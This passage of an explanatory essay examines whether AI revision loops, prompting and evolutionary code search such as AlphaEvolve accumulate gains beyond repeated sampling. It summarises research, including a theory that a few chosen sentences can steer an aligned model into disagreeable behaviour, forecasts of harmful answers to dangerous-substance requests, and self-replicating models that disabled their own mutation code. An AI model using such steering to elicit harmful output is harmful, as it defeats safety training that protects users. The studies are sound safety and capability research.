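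Suppose α is one in a billion and each suitable sentence multiplies the odds that the ill-behaved component produces the next sentence by e^5, or about 148. The probability is then 0.3 per cent after three sentences, about 33 per cent after four and about 99 per cent after five. Best-of-1,000 could raise a one-in-a-billion chance only to one in a million.

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the ill-behaved component averages γ or lower, where γ is negative. They prove that some prompt of

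(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Here β is the logarithm of the factor that each sentence contributes, at a minimum and on average. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the prompt needs six sentences. Because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two. Using best-of-n to pick the best-behaved response adds (log n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length, or 1.4 for n = 1,000.

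Besides a positive α, this requires the two components' predictions of what comes next to keep differing by an average KL divergence of more than β per sentence, however long the text grows. The ill-behaved component must also behave badly after every possible prompt, and every sentence must have an objective behaviour score. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long piece of work.

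A persona, such as a rude assistant, might roughly satisfy these conditions, but a rare skill might not. A model that writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts doesn't necessarily contain a component that would reliably write correct proofs if given the right prompt.

Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They fed sentences from the copy to the ordinary chat model, which turned disagreeable after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A standard prompt telling the chat model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

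Wolf and colleagues also show that a model's own replies can work against a user, because a polite refusal in the context raises the odds of the well-behaved component. A loop that keeps outputs could shift those odds either way, depending on which outputs it keeps. The loop would also have to find its own sentences, whereas Wolf and colleagues took theirs directly from the disagreeable copy.

Prompting also has limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that most long answers have no short prompt that makes them more likely than not, because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers and each prompt can make at most one answer that likely. They also prove that if the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the answer's average log-probability per token.

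Neither result rules out large effects on traits, since many different answers can show the same trait. Small average gains per token also add up over a long answer. An average gain of 0.01 nats per token in log-probability makes a 10,000-token answer e^100 times as likely.

Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues prove that once a prompt is long enough relative to the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. A loop that only adds to its context could eventually reach that prompt length, although the theorem gives no practical figure for it.

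They also show that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no fast method can decide this for every model and task. People still often find good prompts, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

### A behaviour with ten parts

Suppose a behaviour has ten parts, and each part independently comes out right with a chance of 1 in 16. A single draw gets all ten right with a chance of 1 in 16^10, so it takes about 1.1 trillion draws on average to get the whole behaviour.

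The model can also produce one part at a time, with a scorer checking each part and the loop keeping it once it is right. Each part takes 16 tries on average, so all ten take 160, and each try is a tenth as long as a full draw. If the model instead redraws all the missing parts together and the loop keeps the correct ones, Arthur's formula for the unordered search gives about 46 rounds.

The weights don't change, so the model's chance of producing the whole behaviour from the starting context is still 1 in 1.1 trillion, even though it has a 1 in 16 chance of completing the behaviour on the next try once nine parts are in the context.

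*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a model that writes D random binary digits when the only acceptable string is all zeros. On average, checking only finished strings takes D × 2^D calls to the model, while checking each digit as it appears takes 2D. For 40 digits, the first method takes about 44 trillion calls and the second takes 80.

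The loop needs fewer tries only if it both detects partial successes and keeps them. Someone who scores every part but starts each attempt from scratch still needs 1.1 trillion tries. Someone who keeps a draft and redraws one random part at a time, but learns only whether the whole is complete, also needs more than a trillion changes on average, because they keep overwriting correct parts.

Many scorers fall somewhere in between. A test suite may give a program no credit until it reads its input correctly, which already takes several correct pieces of code. If the scorer can recognise only groups of parts, the loop must get each group right in one go:

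| Smallest group the scorer recognises | Groups needed | Expected tries in total |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 10 | 160 |
| Two parts | 5 | 1,280 |
| Five parts | 2 | about 2.1 million |
| All ten parts | 1 | about 1.1 trillion |

A cleverer search doesn't always help when partial successes are invisible. Botta and colleagues construct a task in which the model contains a secret string of D − 1 digits and can finish acceptably only after that exact string. A wrong guess doesn't reveal how many digits are wrong. They prove that the expected number of calls grows like 2^(D−1) for any method, including those that keep and revise drafts.

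Their 2D figure also assumes a perfect checker, which can always tell whether an unfinished string can still become acceptable. Trained checkers make mistakes, and Botta and colleagues note that a checker's accuracy probably depends on how unfamiliar the unfinished text is. Checks may therefore be less reliable in a loop meant to reach unusual outputs.

### Comparing a loop with fresh draws

A researcher can test whether a loop has gone beyond its starting context by estimating how often a trait appears in fresh draws and comparing that with how often it appears after the loop. The researcher should fix the trait and the budget beforehand, and use a judge other than the loop's own scorer so that outputs the scorer wrongly rates highly don't count as successes.

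Both sides of the comparison need the same weights, sampling settings and budget. Tokens or computing time measure the budget better than calls do, because a loop's later prompts contain earlier drafts and take longer to process. The budget also includes the scorer's work.

Suppose that each run of the loop uses as much compute as 160 fresh draws, and that 20 of 50 runs end with an output that has the trait. An equal-compute comparison is 50 batches of 160 fresh draws, or 8,000 draws. If none of them has the trait, the trait's rate per draw is very probably below 3 in 8,000, since at that rate there would be only a 5 per cent chance of never seeing it. A batch of 160 fresh draws would then contain the trait at most 6 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the loop. Even with a perfect scorer, best-of-160 couldn't plausibly have matched the loop.

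The researcher could also take the final context from each run and draw new answers from it without further selection. If the trait appears in one in 16 of these answers, the retained material has changed what the model is likely to produce. If it appears no more often than it did at the start, the loop probably just selected an answer that had the trait by chance.

The comparison holds only for the budget used. If one fresh draw in a thousand has the trait, a batch of 160 will contain it 15 per cent of the time, and a batch of 3,000 will contain it 95 per cent of the time. A loop that beats the small batch may therefore save a lot of money but produce only what more sampling could reach.

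The simplest way to compare the loop with other contexts is to ask for the trait outright. If a plain request produces it, the loop found a behaviour that was already easy to get. A broader check would use many prompts, because rates can vary enormously between them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of several dangerous substances, then estimated how likely each request was to get a harmful answer. The highest probability in a batch rose predictably with the size of the batch. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. These forecasts apply only to more requests of the same kind, and the contexts that a loop builds up may be quite different.

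When fresh draws produce no successes, the true success rate may be anywhere below the limit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a sample of practical size will almost always contain no successes whether the rate is one in 10^10 or one in 10^20. Importance sampling can sometimes tell such rates apart. It draws from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each draw to correct for the change. On transformers with one to four layers, importance sampling worked better than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

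Another method, multilevel splitting, resembles the ten-part loop. It keeps the samples that come closest to the rare event, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. Multiplying the fractions that pass each threshold gives the event's original probability, so ten thresholds that each let through 1 in 16 would give 1 in 1.1 trillion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this method to the internal activations of similarly small models. Their estimates depend on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations, and, like Wu and Hilton, they estimated the chance of a single output token under a specified distribution of inputs. Measuring the base rate of a long, many-part behaviour in a large model is much harder, and researchers can often report only an upper limit.

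## When retained changes add up

The loop that assembled a ten-part behaviour in about 160 tries never lost a part it had found. Real copying is less reliable, especially when a language model rewrites the whole text each time. Improvements then build up only if the loop gains them faster than it loses them. Biologists have long listed the conditions for this in living things, and a recent version of the list also covers drafts and prompts.

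### Conditions for accumulation

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents closely enough to share the advantage.

Arthur extends the conditions to any single thing whose features can change, so they can apply to a draft under revision, which isn't a population and has no offspring. He calls the values of those features at a given moment the thing's state.

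| Lewontin's condition | Arthur's version | In a revision loop |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals differ | Features vary randomly over time | Revisions change some of the text |
| Some survive and reproduce better | Some states last longer than others | The loop replaces a weak draft sooner than a strong one |
| Offspring resemble their parents | Variation stays below the error threshold | Most of what is good in a draft survives each revision |

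When the 23-wheel lock keeps its correct letters, which may come in any order, states closer to the finished phrase last longer. A lock with no correct letters stays that way for 1.7 spins on average, a lock with 22 correct letters stays that way for 26, and the finished phrase stays for good. This happens even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces. Copying the correct letters onto a new lock after every spin would not change these times.

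Arthur's living example is Pando, a huge grove of quaking aspen whose trunks all grow from one root system. New trunks come up within 30 to 40 metres of an existing one, and trunks in good soil last longer, so the grove grows denser there. If new trunks could come up anywhere, the trunks in a good patch wouldn't make new ones more likely there, and its density wouldn't keep rising.

Some changing systems fail the conditions. A single fruit fly fails because its genes stay the same all its life. An agent with fixed weights, prompt and memory fails for the same reason, however long it runs. A population whose members differ only in eye colour fails if no colour helps its owner. The mix of colours will still shift by chance, which biologists call drift. Drift involves no selection, though Arthur notes that it can accumulate too. Random search, including best-of-n, fails because no partial success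 carries over to the next try.

Arthur also offers a quantitative test, in which a process counts as cumulative selection if the expected time to build an adaptation out of L small steps grows no faster than a modest power of L. With blind guessing, that time grows exponentially.

### The error threshold

To find out how much copying error a process can tolerate, Arthur lets correct letters change as well. On each try, a wrong letter changes with probability μ and a correct one with probability ν. A changed letter takes a random value from an alphabet of b letters, so it sometimes comes out the same as before. A correct letter therefore stays correct with probability

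r = 1 − ν + ν/b.

Let π be the share of the time, in the long run, that a given position is correct. Gains and losses must then balance:

(1 − π) × μ/b = π × ν(b − 1)/b, which gives π = μ/(μ + (b − 1)ν).

If letters may come in any order, each position behaves independently, and all L are correct together for a share π^L of the time. Arthur puts the limit at π = 1 − 1/L, where one letter is wrong on average and the whole phrase is right a little over a third of the time. Solving for ν gives the error threshold:

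ν_c = μ/((b − 1)(L − 1)).

For the Weasel phrase with every wrong letter respun each time, the threshold is one in 550. If each correct letter instead has a one in 50 chance of changing each time, two thirds of the letters are still right on average, but the whole phrase is right only about one time in 11,000. At one in ten, it is right one time in three trillion. The threshold falls as L grows, so a loop that can hold ten improvements may not be able to hold a hundred.

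The formula covers poor scoring as well as poor copying. If a loop's scorer recognises only the finished phrase, the loop changes correct and wrong letters equally often. This makes ν equal to μ, which is 550 times too high for this phrase.

For letters that must come in order, Arthur derives a limit of b/((b − 1)(L + 1)), or 4.3 per cent here. This looks too high, because at that rate a single spin would cut a finished phrase to an unbroken run of about 14 letters on average, and the lock would take about 26 spins to recover each of the remaining letters.

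These thresholds assume that the loop accepts every change, including losses. If the loop keeps the old draft unless the revision scores higher, copying errors slow progress but can't lower the draft's score. If a draft has 50 good features and each revision has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling any one of them, about 8 per cent of revisions leave all 50 intact. With 200 features, only one revision in 28,500 leaves them all intact, and progress nearly stops. Having the model write only the lines it is changing avoids much of this slowdown, because software can copy the other lines exactly.

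### How much text survives retelling

Researchers have measured copying errors in language models with a form of the telephone game. A model receives a text and passes on its own version, a fresh instance of the model sees only that version and does the same, and so on down the chain. Nobody scores or rejects any version, so the chain shows what copying does without selection.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news item about library renovations that contained 26 separate details. They ran it through 100 chains of 100 copies each on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompting the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most losses came in the first 20 copies. The text shrank to about 50 words.

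Some kinds of detail lasted far longer than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara report half-lives, meaning the number of copies after which half the details of that kind had gone. Each half-life implies a rate of loss per copy, if the rate is steady:

| Kind of detail | Half-life, in copies | Implied loss per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Place, organisation, money, quantities | over 100 | under 0.7% |
| People's names, dates, the vote count | 7 to 57 | 1% to 9% |
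| Percentages, quotations, durations | 1 to 3 | 21% to 50% |
| Claims and hedges | 1 | 50% |

The loss rate fell after the early copies, but the table still gives a sense of scale. If a loop adds one useful detail every ten copies and loses details with a half-life of 100 copies, it will end up with about 14. With a half-life of three copies, it will have one about half the time. More rounds wouldn't help, because by then the loop loses details as fast as it adds them.

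The losses also depend on the instructions. In an earlier experiment, 15 agents passed on a message under instructions to be as accurate as possible. When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the experiment without that instruction, the reported accuracy vanished. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model for the important parts, which encouraged it to cut, so a prompt that asked for a faithful copy would probably have preserved more.

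### What the text drifts towards

Retelling also pushes text in particular directions. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten passages about artificial sweeteners with the same content but different degrees of confidence, from very hedged to absolutely certain. Their confidence scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After a model had retold the passages 100 times, they all scored around 4.4, and the gap between the most and least confident had shrunk by 87.5 per cent.

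Chains can also add things. Another passage described three views on data privacy and attributed each to people who held it. After 100 copies, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 per cent. The texts had also gained an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists, although the original had none. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that each structured version makes the next one more likely to be structured. This is retention without selection, because the kept text changes later text but nobody has chosen it over an alternative.

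Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this pull for six models, all now outdated. They started from 20 texts written by people, ran chains of 50 copies, and asked the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For properties such as length and toxicity, they fitted a line

final value = I + s × starting value.

If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves the property. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it starts. If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains move the property towards I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor's position. They call 1 − s its strength. For example, with I = 4 and s = 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 10 end the first chain at 4 and 6, and further chains bring both closer to 5.

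Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this measure. The strongest attractors were for toxicity, at levels close to zero. Attractors were also stronger in less constrained tasks, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. For two models, the versions trained to follow instructions settled on shorter and more difficult texts than the versions without that training, so developers can shift an attractor unintentionally.

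A single copy may reveal little about where a chain will end up. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model, but after nine copies Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Agents in a group also grow more alike without anyone choosing among their outputs. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had ten agents write stories and then make new ones from their neighbours' stories for ten generations. With each generation, the stories became more similar to one another, and this happened fastest when every agent could see every other agent's work. In a separate chain of 50 agents, the story kept the word "magic" almost throughout, and its meaning changed little from generation 14 to 41. The results are preliminary because each group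 setup was run only five times and the 50-agent chain only once.

### Telling selection from the model's own leanings

A language model that produces variants will make some changes more often than others before any scorer sees them. If a revision adds a numbered list to a text without one with probability u, and removes an existing list with probability v, the share of drafts with a list approaches u/(u + v). With u at 2 per cent and v at half of one per cent, the share rises from zero towards 80 per cent, and gets halfway there in about 27 revisions. Somebody who saw only the first and last drafts could easily conclude, wrongly, that the scorer had rewarded lists.

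Researchers who study human culture have the same problem. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) distinguishes preservative selection, in which people pass on some items more often than others, from biased transformation, in which they change items as they pass them on. Whether a change counts as selection or transformation depends on what counts as an item. People who retell Little Red Riding Hood tend to keep the wolf and the disguise and lose other parts, which is transformation if the item is the whole story and selection if the items are its components.

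The usual question about an AI loop is whether the scorer caused the change, and a neutral run can answer it. In a neutral run, the same model revises the same starting text with the same prompts, but the loop keeps revisions at random instead of by score. Changes that appear in both the scored and neutral runs come from the model or from chance, and only the difference between the runs is due to selection. Comparing the final draft with the original can't separate selection from these other causes.

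Chance alone can remove rare things. A word that appears on average once per 10,000 words of a text has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 words. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained successive language models on text from their predecessors, starting from *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. For a simple model based on three-word sequences, sampling accounted for the loss of rare words. Adding fresh text from the original book restored them, much as migrants restore rare genes to an isolated population.

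The model's tendencies can also counteract the scorer's selection. If each copy has a 50 per cent chance of dropping a caveat, a loop that makes five copies per round has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one that keeps it. But if the text needs ten caveats and each survives independently, only one copy in 1,024 will keep them all, on average. The loop would then need about 710 copies per round for an even chance of producing at least one with all ten.

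### Language models that copy themselves

In most AI loops, a program outside the model does the copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built small models that produce their own offspring, so researchers can watch selection act on the copying itself.

Each model's genome is a text string containing a Python program. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the model writes out the genome one byte at a time. A sandbox runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to write the same genome. The sandbox picks each byte at random according to the model's probabilities, so the model sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

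Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors, such as saving the new model under a name that the sandbox didn't look for. To check whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added comments, which Python ignores. One offspring changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring had the same change.

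This replicator was unsuitable for an experiment on selection because it already copied itself well and almost any change to its code broke it. Hintze therefore deliberately built one that copied itself poorly. Its width, learning rate and other settings came from 48 short lines of arithmetic, written as comments so that a damaged line couldn't crash the program. Several lines contributed to each setting, so losing one usually changed the setting only a little. With a very low starting learning rate, the model memorised its genome badly, and only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies.

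A population of 100 models then competed, each with a fixed budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the ancestor took 15.6 trillion and producing each offspring took another one trillion, so the ancestor could produce 24. The sandbox pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random. A model had more offspring in the pool if it needed fewer operations to train, and more of them worked if it copied accurately.

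Over 16 generations, the rate of exact copying rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations caused the rise, each by joining two lines and disabling both. The first appeared in generation 2 and made the model wider, which raised exact copies from 2 of 24 offspring to 12 of 21. The second appeared a generation later among that model's descendants and increased the learning rate, which brought exact copies to 21 of 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had both mutations. This is cumulative selection, though only two steps in a single population. Hintze doesn't report whether the second mutation would have helped without the first.

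An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by how little they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

A longer accumulation came from a genome that also carried instructions for a simple game, in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The instructions were 64 letters long, with 12 possible values for each letter, giving about 10^69 combinations. Hintze had the training program vary only those letters, about four per offspring. At each step, 20 offspring competed on the game, and the best one that could still reproduce became the next parent. The score started at 47.5 per cent, about what random letters achieve. After eight steps it had passed 77.5 per cent, the most that any player without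 memory can score, and at step 107 it reached 100 per cent. Nobody knows how many combinations play perfectly, so the odds of drawing one at random are also unknown. An ordinary program that mutated the letters did about as well, so using a language model to do the copying gave no particular advantage.

Material decayed when selection did not act on it. Over 300 steps, a story in another genome shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and 26 of 100 facts in a third genome acquired errors. At step 97 in the game-playing line, even the code that produced the variation deteriorated and could no longer write three of the twelve letters.

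Hintze also tried copying and mutating the weights directly, with 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The surviving players improved only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent. At the highest rate, most populations exceeded the error threshold and died out, because mutations broke the copying code faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others at that rate commented out the line of code that causes mutations. Their copies became exact, so selection had no variation to act on and evolution stopped.

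None of this is yet practical for a capable model. Hintze trained a new model on output from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, and two billion tokens of training took about two days on a data-centre chip. The new model copied the genome well but recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard benchmarks. Loops that accumulate text without changing the weights need far less computation.

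### Blind variation, learning and search

The mutations in Hintze's population were blind, but an agent can also learn from experience or try several changes and keep the best. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly these processes recover when conditions change.

In their model, the environment is in one of two states each generation, α with probability p and β otherwise. Members of a lineage choose action a with probability f and action b otherwise. Those who choose a reproduce only in state α, and those who choose b only in state β. Each successful individual leaves m offspring. The lineage's expected growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

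p log(mf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − f)),

which is highest when f = p. A lineage that always chose a would die out the first time β came up. The growth lost by choosing some other f is

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which is the KL divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's.

Now p changes permanently from p_old to p_new. A small share q₀ of the population already happens to behave ideally for the new conditions, and everyone else still has f = p_old. Lo and Zhao ask how long it takes for the population's loss to fall to a given fraction of its initial value.

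If behaviour never changes within a lineage, the population can adapt only as the ideal lineage outgrows the other. Its advantage per generation, Δ, is the value of R(p_old) under the new conditions. When the ideal lineage starts out rare, the wait is about

log(1/q₀)/Δ

generations. With p going from 0.4 to 0.6, Δ is 0.081, so making the ideal lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. If q₀ is zero, the population never adapts. Lo and Zhao call this Darwinian evolution, but they leave out mutation, and without mutation selection only changes how common the existing behaviours are. By the definitions used for AI outputs, that is filtering spread over many generations.

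When learning is inherited, improvement no longer depends on a few members that happen to be well adapted. Each generation of the badly adapted lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the ideal, then passes the improvement on. The loss eventually shrinks exponentially at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ) per generation, even if q₀ is zero. The factor of 2 appears because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small.

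With search, each generation also tries n variants before learning. Every variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and a limit ρ, and an evaluator keeps the variant closest to the ideal. This adds 2G to the rate, where

G = E[−log(1 − ρU)]

and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. If ρ is 1, G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly like log n. If ρ is smaller, G can never exceed −log(1 − ρ), however many variants the agent tries.

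Lo and Zhao simulated the change from 0.4 to 0.6 with q₀ at one in 10,000, λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5:

| Source of improvement | Generations until 1% of the loss remains |
|---|---|
| Selection among fixed lineages | about 145 |
| Inherited learning | 22 |
| Learning and one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Learning and ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

They prove that learning beats fixed lineages in the long run if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8 per cent here, and that search always adds to learning.

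The formulas also show why several rounds can do more than one large batch. With ρ at 1 and no learning, trying 100 variants in a single round typically leaves about 0.6 per cent of the gap. Trying them one at a time, each starting from the last, typically leaves e^(−100) of it. But Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is an improvement, so keeping even a single untested variant helps. Real revisions often make things worse, so the actual advantage of several rounds depends on how many revisions are improvements and how well the scorer can recognise them.

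Random changes to a model can be useful when the problem keeps changing. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) proves that randomly altering the coefficients of a fully trained model does not improve it on average if the problem stays the same. When the problem changes unpredictably, however, a group of altered models may include one that suits the new conditions. In tests on artificial regression problems, the altered group contained the best model after about 80 per cent of the changes to the problem.

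Faster adaptation does not help if the evaluator has the wrong target. Lo and Zhao analyse a version in which search and learning move behaviour towards another value, p̃, instead of p_new. The lineage approaches p̃ as quickly as it would have approached p_new, and more variants speed this up. The evaluator keeps measuring improvement, but the true loss settles at R(p̃).

The population still recovers in the model, because real reproductive success doesn't depend on the evaluator and some individuals behaved correctly from the start. Recovery can be very slow if the target is only slightly wrong. With p_new at 0.6 and p̃ at 0.55, the correct lineage's advantage falls to about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would take roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 114 against a lineage that had stayed at 0.4. A loop that keeps a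 single draft and uses only its own scorer has no such correct lineage, so it would stay at 0.55.

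## Archives of programs and agent code

A loop can keep an archive of many scored variants instead of a single draft, and start each new variant from any of them. Researchers have taken this approach furthest with computer programs, because a machine can run a program and score the result without anyone reading the code.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) both use a language model to search for programs that score well on a stated problem, such as packing circles into a square. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the loop as a few lines of code. Each round goes like this:

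1. Software draws a parent program from the archive, plus a few other stored programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
3. The model writes a change to the parent.
4. Software applies the change, which produces a child program.
5. An evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. If the child is promising, it goes into the archive with its scores.

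The user supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude. The model's weights never change. A child program is retained when it enters the archive, and it can influence later programs when a prompt includes it. If the user emptied the archive after every round, the model would see only the starting program each time, and the procedure would become best-of-n.

AlphaEvolve usually prompts the model for an exact passage to find and its replacement, which avoids the copying errors of a full rewrite.

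Always choosing the top-scoring parent would soon fill the archive with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on two older ideas to prevent this. MAP-Elites sorts variants by kind and keeps the best of each. Island models evolve several populations separately and only occasionally let variants move between them.

FunSearch changed a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, drawn from two Gemini models. According to Novikov and colleagues, larger models help AlphaEvolve but didn't help FunSearch.

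### Fifteen changes to one program

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches numerically for matrix multiplication schemes and scores better when it finds schemes with fewer multiplications. The initial program was a standard search that started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step. Novikov and colleagues print a version reached after 15 mutations. It starts from smaller random numbers, uses a different optimiser and penalises very large values. It also adds random noise that fades as the search goes on, and a penalty, growing from zero, for entries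 that aren't whole or half numbers.

That last penalty suits the evaluator, which rounds every entry to a whole or half number before checking a scheme, so that a scheme can't pass because of numerical error. The model had already been prompted for nearly whole numbers, so the idea wasn't its alone.

The program grew in stages, through 15 mutations, but this doesn't show that the stages were necessary. The model might have written an equally good program in a single attempt if someone had sampled it enough times.

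AlphaEvolve can also retain the constructions that its programs find. For many of the 50 or so open mathematical problems that Novikov and colleagues tried, each new program received the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs made large improvements to crude constructions, and later ones specialised in fine-tuning. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of the problems and beat it on about 20 per cent.

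### Removing the archive

Novikov and colleagues tested what the archive contributes by giving the model the same starting program every time. They did this on the matrix search and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. On both tasks, the full system did significantly better with the same amount of computing. The results are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't give the size of the gap.

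Independent samples with an equal budget are the right comparison, but this version may have put them at a disadvantage. If the model still answered with small edits, every sample had to stay close to a crude starting program. Someone who wanted a good program from independent samples would ask the model to write a complete program each time.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and compares it with plain evolution and with no evolution. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles. For 26 circles, plain evolution matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Configurations that showed the model two or three other stored programs as inspiration beat AlphaEvolve, while those that showed none didn't.

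An archive can't supply ideas that the model never produces. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) ran an evolutionary loop with and without a step that researches the problem in outside sources. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the score without research rose from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and never improved again. With research, it reached 0.815 in the fifth generation. Progress came in sudden jumps, and the best program so far wasn't always chosen as the next parent.

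### Simple sampling on the same problems

Other experiments suggest that archives contribute much less. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two simple methods. One, best-of-n, draws programs independently and keeps the best. The other, a sequential method, generates a batch of programs, picks a few at random from those that ran without crashing, and puts them in the prompt for the next batch.

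The sequential method keeps programs but never favours high-scoring parents over low-scoring ones. It is close to a neutral run, except that it discards programs that fail and picks the best program of the whole run at the end.

The comparison on mathematical problems and on heuristics for hard optimisation problems was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. On machine-learning competitions, the comparison was with AIDE, an agent that builds a tree of programs.

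| Task | Budget for each method | Independent draws match or beat the evolutionary system | Sequential method matches or beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 competitions | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation heuristics | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 problems | 8 of 10 |

The mathematical comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because each problem cost more than $70 across the three methods. It also used a mixture of Gemini 2.5 models, including cheaper ones, whereas the simple methods used only the strongest. But Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because the defaults weren't competitive.

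They estimated the luck of the independent draws from a large pool of programs. If c of n programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, a random selection of k programs contains at least one of them with probability

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three such programs in a pool of 2,000, for example, a budget of 500 draws would include one about 58 per cent of the time. This accounts for chance in the simple method's results but not in ShinkaEvolve's single run.

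Prompts can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve normally receives expert hints about circle packing, and with them it found the best known packing in all three runs. With a prompt that contained little beyond the problem, it did so in one run out of three. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical errors.

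In an earlier workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported that independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems, compared with four in the later work. For circle packing, at least, the workshop version used a better prompt, which included an exact routine for calculating the circles' sizes. Since the results can change this much with the set-up, the comparison isn't strong evidence for either side.

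The way people formulate a problem can matter more than either. On one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues widened the class of functions and made the calculation more stable, every method reached 0.3482. They also cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), where a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

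### Where earlier programs help

Independent sampling looks better on these mathematical problems partly because each program could run for up to five minutes and conduct its own numerical search, repeatedly improving one packing. A single draw can therefore contain a great deal of cumulative improvement, made while the program runs rather than in the archive.

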